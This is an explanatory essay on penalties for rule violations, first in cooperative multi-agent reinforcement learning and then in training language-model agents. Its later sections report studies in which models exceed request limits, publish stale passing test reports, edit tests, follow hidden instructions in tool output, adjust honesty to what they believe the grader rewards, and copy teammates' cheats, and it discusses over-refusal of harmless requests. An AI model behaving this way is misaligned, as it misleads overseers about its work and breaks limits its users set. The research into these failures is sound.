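Two robots carry a beam together, and each decides separately which way to go. The table gives invented rewards for one trip. The budget allows an average of 0.5 violations per trip.

| Choices | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the shortcut over the walkway | 2 | 1 |
| Both take the detour | 1 | 0 |
| One takes each, and they drop the beam | 0 | 1 |

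If the robots can see the same coin toss, they can take the shortcut on heads and the detour on tails, which earns 1.5 on average and exactly meets the budget. If each tosses its own coin, they drop the beam half the time and average a reward of 0.75 and 0.75 violations. Without a shared coin, the best they can do within the budget is to always take the detour, for a reward of 1.

Multipliers don't reliably produce this solution. When the weight is below 1, the best joint choice is the shortcut, which exceeds the budget on every trip. When the weight is above 1, the best joint choice is the detour, which leaves the budget unused, so the multiplier falls until the robots return to the shortcut. The expression above has a minimum of 1.5 at λ = 1, and the best compliant reward is 1, so the duality gap is 0.5.

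In *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) proved that such gaps can occur in cooperative teams where every agent sees the full state but makes its random choices independently. A gap appears exactly when the best solution requires the agents to coordinate those choices, and they constructed a problem with a gap of 0.75. If the agents may coordinate, the team is in effect a single agent and the gap disappears. The conference also lists the paper as *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

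By contrast, an earlier theorem in Khan and Subramanian's *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) states that strong duality holds for cooperating agents with different information (a POMDP is a decision problem in which agents see only part of the state). Their agents also randomise independently, but Khan and Subramanian let each agent's policy depend on its entire history, while Chen and colleagues allow only the current state.

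Memory can replace a shared coin in a repeated task, because robots that count their trips can take the shortcut on odd trips and the detour on even ones. But memory doesn't help on a single trip. The single-trip beam problem satisfies all of Khan and Subramanian's conditions and still has a gap of 0.5, so their theorem can't be correct as stated. The proof fails where it treats an average of two team policies as another policy that independent agents could follow. In the beam problem, that average is the shared coin toss. Whether multipliers are sufficient depends on whether the agents can coordinate their random choices.

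The beam problem also limits a result by Feng, Dorothy and Fu. They establish strong duality for Markov potential games with one shared constraint by assuming that some policy stays strictly within the budget. Markov potential games include teams with a common reward. The beam problem has such a policy, so this condition isn't enough by itself when agents randomise independently. Other researchers now allow for a duality gap, as *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) does for cooperating agents.

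Chen and colleagues also showed that when there is a gap, the shortfall in task return shrinks towards zero with more rounds of training, but their bound on violations never falls below twice the gap. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all rounds, so it doesn't cover using the last round's policy. In their problem with a gap of 0.75, the multiplier method broke the constraints in every round.

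One proposed alternative uses no multipliers. At each step, the agents check whether any constraint is violated by more than a small tolerance. If one is, they train only to reduce that violation, and otherwise they train only on the task reward. This method came close to the best solution in the problem where multipliers failed. In a second problem, multipliers found the best policy in one round, while the alternative stayed over its limit permanently from some starting points. The alternative works best when the benefit of a joint action is close to the sum of separate benefits for each agent. That condition is a poor fit for tasks such as two robots having to agree on a route.

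A designer can also remove the cause of the gap by giving all agents the same random number at the start of each episode, in both training and use. This restores their shared source of randomness, but the robots would then use it to agree on when to cross the walkway. That is acceptable only if the budget is an average and nobody minds which trips break the rule.

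## Deciding which agent pays for a team's violation

A penalty weight sets how much a violation reduces reward. With several agents, the designer also has to decide whose reward to reduce. The penalty can go to the agent that triggered the violation detector, to every agent equally, or to each agent according to its responsibility. The factory experiment can't show which option is best, because the algorithms it compared differed in more than how they assigned the penalty.

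### One collision under three rules

Suppose robot A is driving down an aisle. Robot B can either wait or pull out in front of A, which saves B time worth 0.4 in reward. If B pulls out while A is driving at normal speed, they collide half the time. A can prevent the collision by slowing to a crawl, which reduces its reward by 0.8. A collision carries a total penalty of 4. The detector reads the front bumpers, so it identifies A as the robot that hit something.

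The two robots do best together if B waits and A drives normally. The table shows what they learn under each rule, starting from a stage of training when B often pulls out.

| Who pays the 4 | A's best response when B pulls out | B's best response to that |
|---|---|---|
| A, whose bumper registered the impact | Crawl (−0.8, against −2) | Pull out (0.4, against 0) |
| Both robots, 2 each | Crawl (−0.8, against −1) | Pull out (0.4, against 0) |
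| B, which pulled out | Drive normally (0, against −0.8) | Wait (0, against −1.6) |

If only agent A is penalized for a collision, agent B never loses any reward by pulling out, so A learns to always drive very slowly. There are no collisions, so a designer who looked only at compliance would think the penalty had worked.

If the robots share the penalty, they can reach the same outcome, but a second outcome is also stable. While A drives normally, pulling out is worth 0.4 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.6 to B, so B waits and A has no reason to slow down. Which outcome they reach depends on what they learn first, because once A crawls, B has no more collisions to learn from. Both outcomes remain stable if each robot receives the full penalty of 4.

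If B receives the penalty, the only stable outcome is the good one, but A no longer has any reason to avoid B. If A could also prevent the collision by braking slightly and losing 0.01 in reward, it would not learn to do so.

Splitting a penalty also weakens it. If eight robots share the penalty of 4 equally, B loses only 0.5 per collision and gains 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 on average by pulling out, even when A drives normally. The threshold for a single penalty therefore applies to each agent's share.

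### Calculating responsibility

A program needs a definition of responsibility, even when it seems obvious that B caused the collision. In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replay the moments before a violation with different groups of agents switching to their safest actions while the others repeat what they did. A group's value is how much its switch lowers the probability of the violation. Each agent's share of the responsibility is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the group's value over all the orders in which the agents could switch.

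In the aisle, this gives an equal split. Whichever robot switches first lowers the probability from 50% to zero, and the other's switch adds nothing. Either robot could have prevented the collision, so only a right-of-way rule, which the designer has to supply, can single out B. The calculation does assign no responsibility to a third robot on the other side of the warehouse, which would be punished if every robot received the same penalty. It takes a lot of computation in large teams, since eight agents form 256 groups at every step, so Niu and colleagues first narrow down the agents that could be responsible. They designed the method to explain accidents afterwards and tried it on three crash scenarios in a driving simulator.

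In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) use responsibility during training and define it as avoidable risk, which is the predicted risk of an agent's action minus the risk it would have created under a safer version of its policy. This includes risk to others, because the vehicle exposed to a collision may not have caused it. They trained automated cars to merge onto a motorway among simulated human drivers. Their algorithm requires the more responsible cars to reduce their risk more in the next update, rather than giving them a larger penalty.

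When Teng and colleagues gave every car the same responsibility, the main effect was slower driving. In dense traffic, average speed fell from 22.0 to 13.9 metres per second, and the success rate fell from 31% to 13%. The crash rate rose from 4.7% to 6.7%, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs. In medium traffic, the cars also drove much more slowly, but success hardly changed. Each condition had only three training runs, and the responsibility figures depend on a learned model of how other vehicles react, so errors in that model can assign responsibility to the wrong car.

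Shared limits sometimes work better than individual ones. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, compared one violation budget for a whole team with separate budgets that added up to the same total. In a task where several rovers had to observe a target together without colliding, the team budget led to higher rewards as the number of rovers grew. In two pursuit games, the difference was not significant. A team budget may help because a rover in a crowded area can use the part of the budget that the others don't need. But the agents with a team budget also learned from a critic with information about the whole team, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing the budget.

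Individual limits can also lead to inaction. In the pursuit games, agents trained with an older method under individual limits stood still to avoid collisions and failed the task.

### How SafeDiSTL divides a team's cost

A right-of-way rule doesn't always show which agent caused a violation. If three robots push a package into an obstacle, the detector registers only the package. *SafeDiSTL*, published in October 2026, divides the penalty for such a violation among the agents in five steps.

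1. It computes a robustness score for the whole team over the episode. If the score is negative, it gives the size of the worst violation.
2. It adds a cost only when a violation exceeds the worst one so far in the episode. The added cost is the excess, so the costs add up to the worst violation.
3. It calculates how strongly a small change in each agent's action at that step would have changed the score. This includes delayed effects, such as a push that moves the package into an obstacle two seconds later.
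4. It divides each agent's figure by the sum for all agents, which gives the agents' shares. If no action had any effect, the shares are equal.
5. It charges each agent its share of the added cost, multiplied by the number of agents. The average charge therefore equals the team's cost.

Suppose the package must stay at least a certain distance from the obstacle, and over five steps it falls short of that distance by 0, 2, 5, 4 and 6 centimetres. The shares in the table are invented.

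| Step | Violation | Added cost | Shares of A, B and C | Charges to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 3.6, 1.8, 0.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 25%, 25%, 50% | 2.25, 2.25, 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | – | 0, 0, 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.6, 0.6, 1.8 |
| Total | | 6 | | 6.45, 4.65, 6.9 |

The three totals average 6, the size of the worst violation. Under an equal charge, each robot's total would have been 6. Each agent trains on the team's task reward minus its own charges times a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier responds to the undivided cost, so the division doesn't change the team's violation budget.

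Two weaknesses follow from these steps. The fourth step brings no penalty although the package is still too close to the obstacle, and the team could stay 6 centimetres too close for the rest of the episode without further penalty. The shares also measure how strong an agent's influence is but not its direction, as the paper acknowledges. A robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle can be penalised as much as one that pushes it closer. A robot could also lower its share by letting go of the package, which leaves the penalty to the others.

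### Results in transport, navigation and traffic

The paper compares its method with MAPPO trained on task reward alone, with MAPPO-Lagrangian, and with MACPO, which restricts each policy update to keep violations within the budget. It also tests versions of its method that give agents equal shares. Each result averages six training runs. In the transport task, three robots push a package to a goal. The table gives the results with one obstacle. For equal shares, it shows the better of two versions that also penalized a violation only when it was worse than any earlier one.

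| Method | Package delivered | No violation | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, task reward only | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Equal shares | 8.4% | 75.3% | 5.6% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

When the penalty was split equally among the robots, they usually kept the package clear of the obstacle but rarely delivered it. This fits the paper's explanation of the deadlock. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards, but an equal penalty discourages all three from whatever they were doing.

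The paper reports that SafeDiSTL's safe completion rate was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of constrained methods. With one obstacle, however, the strongest alternative was MAPPO without any penalty, and SafeDiSTL's rate was about four times as high. The absolute rates are low. SafeDiSTL's safe completion rate fell to 16.2% with two obstacles and 3.5% with three, compared with 4.5% and 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

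In the navigation task, four agents must pass through two gaps between obstacles while staying in communication range. SafeDiSTL completed 43.9% of episodes safely, 11.1 percentage points more than MAPPO-Lagrangian. The improvement came from reaching the goal more often (71.9% against 53.0%), as its agents stayed in range in slightly fewer episodes. No equal-share version completed more than 12% of episodes safely. One kept the agents in range in 90% of episodes but seldom got them to the goal, and the others mostly failed to keep them in range.

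In the traffic task, six outer regions control how many vehicles they send into a shared centre, which must not become overcrowded. The figures are relative to MAPPO without a penalty.

| Method | Completed trips | Time over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5% | 0.9% |
| MACPO | 47.6% | 0% |
| Equal shares | 78.6% | 0.5% |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4% | 0.3% |

Dividing the cost equally did at least as well here as dividing it by influence, so the division by influence can't explain the advantage over the two older methods. That advantage may come from how the method adds up costs. The multiplier's update rule also mattered. The equal-share version in the table used a fixed step size, and when the researchers switched it to Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes, the agents exceeded the limit as much as they did with no penalty.

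Calculating influence requires a differentiable simulator, which can compute how a small change in an action would alter everything that follows. The derivatives this requires are hard to obtain when objects collide or slide against each other. The alternative is to change each action value slightly, one at a time, and rerun the simulation. In the transport task, three robots each choose two force values at each of 500 steps, so one episode would need up to 3,000 extra runs.

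### Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

An older solution compares what happened with what would have happened without one agent's action. The difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, called the "wonderful life" utility, is

difference reward for agent i = team reward − team reward with i's action replaced by a fixed default

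An agent's difference reward is the team reward minus what the team reward would have been under a default for that agent, such as standing still or being absent. The agent's choice doesn't affect the subtracted term, so any choice that raises its difference reward raises the team reward by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from other agents, which *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* gives as the reason these rewards are easier to learn from than a common one. If eight robots incur penalties that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the team's total has a standard deviation of 2.8, while each robot's difference reward has a standard deviation of only 1.

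For the collision in the aisle, with absence as the default, this method gives A and B a penalty of 4 each, because the collision would not have happened if either had been absent. A distant robot gets no penalty. The individual penalties add up to 8, twice the team's penalty. SafeDiSTL would also give A and B 4 each if they were the whole team and had equal influence. If the team also included the distant robot, A and B would get 6 each, because the average penalty per robot has to stay at 4.

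Difference rewards penalize no one when several agents each cause the same violation. Suppose the team loses 4 whenever the walkway is occupied, and two robots are standing on it. Removing either one leaves the walkway occupied, so both have a difference reward of zero. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) states the general result that, when values add up, an agent's marginal contribution includes only what it alone secures. Penalizing each robot on the walkway separately avoids the problem.

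A counterfactual baseline replaces the fixed default with the agent's average behaviour. A critic estimates the value of the joint action, then subtracts the average value over the actions this agent might have taken, with the other agents' actions unchanged. In the aisle, with A driving normally, the team's expected reward is −1.6 if B pulls out and 0 if it waits. If B pulls out half the time, the average is −0.8, so pulling out scores −0.8 and waiting scores +0.8.

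This needs no differentiable simulator, but it depends on the critic's estimates for actions that no agent took. Violations are often rare, so the critic may have few examples to learn from. Neither technique removes a bad stable outcome. If A crawls and B pulls out, the team's reward is −0.4, and it falls further if only one robot changes its behaviour.

### Agents with goals of their own

So far, neither robot has gained from the other's penalty. Suppose they belong to different companies, and after a collision A has to stop for repairs while B takes over its parcel, worth 1. If A is driving normally and receives the whole penalty, pulling out is now worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 to B. B therefore has a reason to cause collisions that the detector will attribute to A. If they split the penalty, pulling out is worth −0.1 to B, and a parcel worth more than 1.2 would make it worthwhile. If B receives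 the whole penalty, pulling out is worth −1.1. In a team with a common reward, B would have no reason to cause such collisions, because A's losses would reduce B's reward too.

If a detector relies on agents' reports, an agent may report a rival for a violation that never happened, or withhold a report of one that benefits it.

Agents that share all their rewards can still learn not to report unsafe tasks. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, studied teams that earn a reward for every completed task, safe or unsafe. Any agent that witnesses a task can stop it by reporting it, but the team then loses the reward for that task. An auditor checks agents at random and, if one stayed silent about an unsafe task, deducts a fine from the team's reward.

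Suppose an unsafe task is worth 1, and four witnesses share a policy that stays silent with probability p, each deciding independently. If the expected fines total 1.5 when all four stay silent, the team's expected reward is

p⁴ − 1.5p

The expected reward is −0.5 if the agents stay silent and 0 if they report, so the fines make reporting the best policy. But if each of the four agents in a silent team starts to report 1% of the time, the chance of completing the task falls by about 4%, because any of them can stop it, while the fines fall by only 1%. The expected reward drops to about −0.52, and training pushes the agents back to silence. They learn to report only if they already do so more than about 28% of the time, or if the expected fines exceed 4.

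Casheekar and Tangirala tested this with PPO on teams of 64 agents that had already learned to stay silent. They also included safe tasks, because a team that reported everything would stop legitimate work. With one shared network, the agents still completed 99.99% of the unsafe tasks. With the same fines but separate networks for agents that witnessed the same task, they completed 51.2%, and only 9 of these 48 runs brought unsafe completions below 1% while keeping at least 90% of the safe ones. All 48 runs met both thresholds when the agents in a shared network followed a single random draw, so that they reported or stayed silent together.

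Which agents risked a fine mattered as much as the total. In a further test, the researchers kept the audit budget fixed and changed how it was distributed. Unsafe completions were at 99.98% when the budget was spread evenly, but fell to 57.4% when it was concentrated so that one group had reason to report regardless of what the others did. That group's reports stop some of the unsafe tasks, so the remaining agents gain less from staying silent and smaller fines are enough to make them report.

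The event that triggers the fine can also matter. In one example, two witnesses each stay silent about an unsafe task with probability p, and the team earns 1 if the task is completed. If the expected fines for silence total 1.5, the team learns to stay silent when p starts above 75%. If the same fines apply only when the unsafe task is completed, the expected reward becomes p² − 1.5p² = −0.5p², and the team learns to report from any starting p below 100%. The first rule fines each silent agent even if the other witness has stopped the task, while the second fines agents only if the task is completed. Casheekar and Tangirala proved this for a single task and did not test it with neural networks. Their game also assumes that the auditor can tell which tasks are unsafe.

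## Violation penalties in the training of language-model agents

A company can write a rule such as "use at most nine outside requests" into a language-model agent's instructions, and the agent will usually understand it before acting. The robots and small networks in earlier sections learned their rules only through penalties. With a language model, the penalty has to make the agent follow a rule it already knows, even when breaking it would otherwise earn more reward.

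### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

*Shortcuts and Boundaries*, a November 2026 paper by Xinjie Shen, deliberately uses tasks in which an agent can earn more by breaking a rule than by following it. The instructions state the rule, but the software does not stop the agent from breaking it. Each task has one recorded solution that finishes the job within the rules, which proves that compliance is possible, and another that breaks a rule and earns a higher reward. Shen calculates the best compliant reward, or an upper limit on it, to confirm that no compliant solution could earn as much.

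In the API task, the agent has to complete computing jobs before a deadline. It can run them locally or send them to an outside service, and the instructions limit the number of outside requests. Requests beyond the limit still produce useful work, so the task reward, which measures output accurately, increases when the agent breaks the rule. The allocation task has a similar limit on spending. In the repair task, the agent is supposed to fix software and publish a test report, but it can instead publish an old passing report and leave the software broken.

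Shen trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B using GRPO. One version received only the task reward. Another also lost 1 point at the end of any episode that contained a violation. This penalty seems ample. In one worked case, the best compliant solution earns 0.87 and a violating one earns 0.91, so the penalty is 25 times the gain from violating.

The table shows results for the API task. Shen tested each version twice on each of 24 tasks with a restricted allowance, and did the same with a larger one, for 48 attempts in each condition. A violation counts as profitable if the attempt earned more than any compliant attempt could. A work score of 1 means that the agent did all of the work.

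| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, restricted allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Any violation, restricted allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violation, restricted allowance | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done, restricted allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

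All three versions reached the minimum goal in every restricted attempt, so violations account for all the differences in safe completion. On nine similar tasks, the untrained model never broke the limit in 36 attempts, but after training on task reward alone, it broke the limit in 32 of 36.

With the penalty, four of 48 attempts still contained a violation, but none of the four attempts provably earned more than a compliant solution could have. The violations look more like mistakes than deliberate shortcuts, so a larger penalty might not remove them.

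How much the penalty reduces work depends on the allowance. Under the restricted allowance, the penalised model did much less work than the model trained on task reward, but that model did much of its work by breaking the limit. The larger allowance gives a fairer comparison because it permitted the extra requests. Under it, the penalty reduced work by only 0.034, and the penalised model still did more than the untrained one. The penalised model also adjusted to the limit. In one pair of attempts at the same task, it made 9 requests under the restricted allowance and 17 under the larger one.

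On the repair task, the penalty improved performance as well as compliance. The model trained on task reward alone learned to publish misleading reports. It broke the rules in all 48 restricted attempts, and its repair score fell to 0.072. A model trained with the penalty had no violations and scored 0.808. Under more permissive rules, however, it scored 0.813, below the untrained model's 0.926.

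### When only some tasks reward violations

Most real training sets contain many tasks where breaking a rule brings no benefit. Shen therefore mixed the conflict tasks with ordinary ones, where a larger allowance made the most profitable solution legal. After the same amount of training on task reward, the model committed profitable violations in 9 of 48 API attempts when a quarter of its training tasks were conflict tasks, and in 39 of 48 when all of them were.

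Reducing conflict tasks to a quarter of the training mixture only delayed the violations. After 128 updates, the model trained on this mixture committed profitable violations in 47 of 48 attempts. The run used 2,048 training attempts, so about 500 attempts at conflict tasks were enough to produce this behavior. The ordinary tasks may also have contributed, because they rewarded the same heavy use of outside requests.

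### Repairing a model that already breaks the rules

A developer may discover violations only after training. To test whether the penalty could repair a model that had already learned to break the rules, Shen continued the model's training either with the penalty or without it. With the penalty, the model still broke the API limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 without it. On the allocation task, it broke the rules in 31 attempts with the penalty and 43 without it. The penalty slightly reduced the work completed on the API task (0.995 against 1.000) and increased it on the allocation task (0.767 against 0.661).

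This is far worse than the 4 violations in 48 attempts when the penalty applied from the start, although the two tests used different selections of tasks. In the factory experiment, agents trained with two of the three algorithms complied almost as well when most penalties arrived late. But those agents had never earned any reward by breaking the soft rules, whereas the language model had already learned that violations increased its reward.

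GRPO may also have limited the repair, because it compares each attempt only with others in the same group. If every attempt in a group breaks the rule, the penalty lowers each reward and the group average by 1, so the comparison doesn't change. When a model breaks the rule in 92% of its attempts, all eight attempts break it in about half of the groups, and the penalty has no effect there. At 27%, the rate before training, about nine groups in ten contain both compliant and violating attempts. A developer could try to make mixed groups more common by first showing the model some compliant solutions.

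### Rules that training did not cover

Shen also tested the models on rules that had never carried a penalty during training. For the first three rows of the table, the models had trained on the API and allocation tasks. The first rule gives each account its own request limit. In the second, the owner changes the evidence needed for approval while the agent is preparing a product for release. The third adds a permission that the owner withdraws and later restores. For the last row, the models had trained only on the repair task.

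| New rule | Attempts per model | Violations before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limit for each account | 96 | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Changing evidence | 64 | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| Changing evidence and permission | 64 | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| Spending limit | 62 | 63% | 74% | 63% |

The penalty's effect carried over well to the first two rules and less well to the third. In both release tasks, every model completed all of the work, so better compliance did not reduce output. With the spending limit, the penalty prevented task training from increasing violations, but the penalised model still broke the rule exactly as often as the untrained one.

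The penalised model's results also varied with the setting. Shen rewrote the changing-evidence task for several industries without altering the underlying rules. The model completed 42 of 48 attempts safely in the warehouse version but only 22 of 48 in the public services version.

All of these tests gave the penalty favourable conditions. A compliant solution always existed. The detector was perfect because the task software recorded every relevant action and the agent couldn't alter the checks, whereas a company's own detector will miss some violations and raise false alarms. The same checks also defined a violation in training and testing. Each agent worked alone, and each comparison used only one trained model per reward scheme. Shen notes that stronger models may start out safer, and that how model size affects what models learn from task reward is untested.

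Shen also tried two outside benchmarks, but describes only selected cases in which models trained on task reward cheated. These cases are evidence that cheating learned in training can carry over to other tasks, but they don't show whether the penalty's benefits also carry over.

### Rewards with several safety terms

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) train tool-using agents with several safety terms in the reward. They reward the agent for carrying out harmless requests without asking and for refusing malicious ones. For a risky but legitimate request, such as deleting files, the agent has to ask the user and then follow the user's answer. It also has to warn the user when a tool returns text with hidden instructions. A formatting error cancels the whole reward.

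The term for malicious requests at first checked only for tool calls in the official format, but the models still tried to call tools without using that format. Sha and colleagues therefore added a second program that checks whether the answer is a refusal. In general, penalising only the violations a detector catches can leave others in place.

The table gives scores out of 100 for a model with 14 billion parameters. Lower scores are better in the middle column.

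| Version | Recognises risky user requests | Falls for hidden instructions | Makes correct calls in harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.9 | 12.4 | 95.5 |
| Untrained, with a warning in the prompt | 91.5 | 0.1 | 59.3 |
| Trained on user requests | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68.5 |
| Trained on user requests and tool output | 43.5 | 3.0 | 67.3 |

Training on user requests alone made the model follow hidden instructions about four times as often. Adding the terms for tool output solved that problem but halved the score on user requests. This looks like an interaction between safety terms, but measuring it would require training another model on tool output alone. The evidence for that increase in following hidden instructions is also mixed, since training on user requests lowered the score on an enhanced version of the test from 43.6 to 34.2.

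The larger model's score on a public test of harmless tool calls fell from 95.5 to 67.3, although Sha and colleagues write that general performance does not fall significantly. The smaller model lost only 4 points on the same test. Both models improved on the team's own test of ordinary tasks, possibly because that test resembled the training data.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge safety. The agent attempts each task four times, and the judge compares the attempts in pairs. An attempt gets 1 point for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie, so its safety score ranges from 0 to 3. The reward also includes up to 2 points for correct formatting and a penalty when a turn exceeds 400 tokens.

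In one ablation, a test that removes or replaces part of a method, the judge labelled each attempt as appropriate or inappropriate instead of ranking attempts in pairs. Qwen2.5-7B then refused 79% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% under the original method, and hidden instructions succeeded 44% of the time instead of 33%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of group comparisons described above. The model learns nothing from the labels if all four attempts get the same one, but the judge can often still rank those attempts in pairs. In another ablation, they removed the separate passage in which the model can reason about safety before acting, and refusal of harmful tasks fell to 59%.

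They also repeated the full training six times with identical settings. Refusal of harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94%, so the drop to 79% may be chance, but the drop to 59% probably isn't. This variation is a reason for caution about single training runs in other studies. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, the penalised model's safe completion rate was 19 points above the untrained model's. Refusal rates across the six identical runs varied by the same amount, though refusal is a different measure. The penalised model's 67-point lead over the model trained on task reward is much harder to attribute to chance.

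The length penalty makes one of Agarwal and colleagues' best results hard to interpret. Before training, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 1,172 tokens per turn on harmless tasks. A turn of that length would lose (1,172 − 400) ÷ 400 = 1.9 points, nearly as much as winning two comparisons earns. After training, the model's turns averaged 262 tokens, and the share of harmless tasks it completed on another benchmark rose from 44% to 85%. The researchers did not train a model without the length penalty, so the improvement may have little to do with the safety score.

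### Refusing permitted work

Shen's tasks discourage an agent from refusing everything, because the agent is rewarded for work and a compliant solution always exists. When training includes requests that the agent should refuse, the designer also has to ensure that unnecessary refusals lower the reward. The warning prompt in Sha and colleagues' comparison had no such safeguard against unnecessary refusals. With the prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.3 out of 100 on their test of ordinary tasks, compared with 75 without it.

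The same training can make one model refuse fewer harmless tasks and another refuse more. After Agarwal and colleagues trained Phi-4, its refusal rate for harmless tasks in one benchmark fell from 43% to 19%. It also became less safe, as its refusal rate for harmful tasks fell from 94% to 88% and the success rate of hidden instructions rose from 28% to 39%. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate for harmless tasks on the same benchmark rose from 13% to 23%.

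Wang and colleagues, whose models could look up safety rules before answering, put a price on both mistakes. A safe response to a harmful request earns 1.5. A harmless request that merely sounds dangerous earns 0.5 for a safe response and another 1 if the model actually helps. Suppose the model thinks a request is harmful with probability p, and that helping with a harmful request would earn nothing. Then, leaving out the other terms,

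expected reward for refusing = 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + p

expected reward for helping = 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 1.5p

Refusing is better when p is above 0.4. Without the extra point for helping, refusing would be better at any p above zero.

The results suggest this balance can work. Before training, Qwen3-4B gave safe responses in 65.7% of cases on the safety benchmarks and refused 6.0% of harmless requests. After learning from example answers, it gave safe responses in 96.0% of cases but refused 16.3% of harmless requests. Reinforcement learning then raised the safe response rate to 98.9% and brought refusals of harmless requests back down to 6.0%. These last figures come from the full method, which also gives more weight to the rarer choice in a group of attempts, whether that is looking up the rules or answering directly.

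They introduced that weighting because the model had begun to look up the rules too often. They also tried a simpler solution, a penalty of 0.1 for looking up rules on requests that only sounded dangerous. In fewer than 50 training steps, the model stopped looking up rules for these requests altogether. Such a small penalty may have had this large effect because GRPO magnifies a difference of 0.1 when every attempt in a group otherwise earns the same reward, as with the tiny length penalty described earlier. Safety hardly changed, at 98.7% with the penalty and 99.1% without it, but the average score on general reasoning tests fell from 76.5% to 74.5%.

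### Following the rule or pleasing the grader

A penalty can make a model comply by teaching it either to follow the rule or to do whatever the grader, the program that scores the model, appears to reward. Both kinds of model earn the same reward as long as the grader enforces the rule, so the penalty can't favour one over the other, even if the grader detects every violation. They may behave differently once the grader is gone or starts to reward something else.

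Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them. Højmark and colleagues did not put these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

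They applied this method to versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
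|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so a developer who tested it only in that condition would have thought it was honest.

The same trend appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership. When users and leadership conflicted, the models' behaviour changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also studied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one style choice, reversing the grader's supposed preference shifted this version's behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the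 original model. For a similar pair of Kimi K2.5 models, the shifts were 15 and 2 points respectively.

This evidence does not test violation penalties directly, and the trend in o3 comes from a single training run. But the evidence gives a reason to doubt that good behaviour under a penalty will last. Højmark and colleagues argue that training against bad behaviour may only update a model's beliefs about what earns reward in a particular setting, without changing its goals.

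Shen's results on new rules fit either explanation. The penalised model followed some rules that had never carried a penalty, so it learned more than a list of forbidden actions. It may have learned to respect limits in its instructions, or that graders in tasks like these check whether it does. To separate the two, a researcher could train one copy of the penalised model on documents in which the grader checks permissions, and another on documents in which it doesn't. If violations returned only in the second copy, the model's compliance would depend on the grader. If they did not return, the result would be harder to interpret, because models don't always apply what they learn from such documents.

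### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model that follows the rules when working alone may break them after seeing another agent do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. In one experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

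The models did not learn from rewards during these experiments, so Vaid measured the effect of exposure to other agents, not of penalty training. In one experiment, the share of agents that copied a cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the shared record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the teammate who wrote it.
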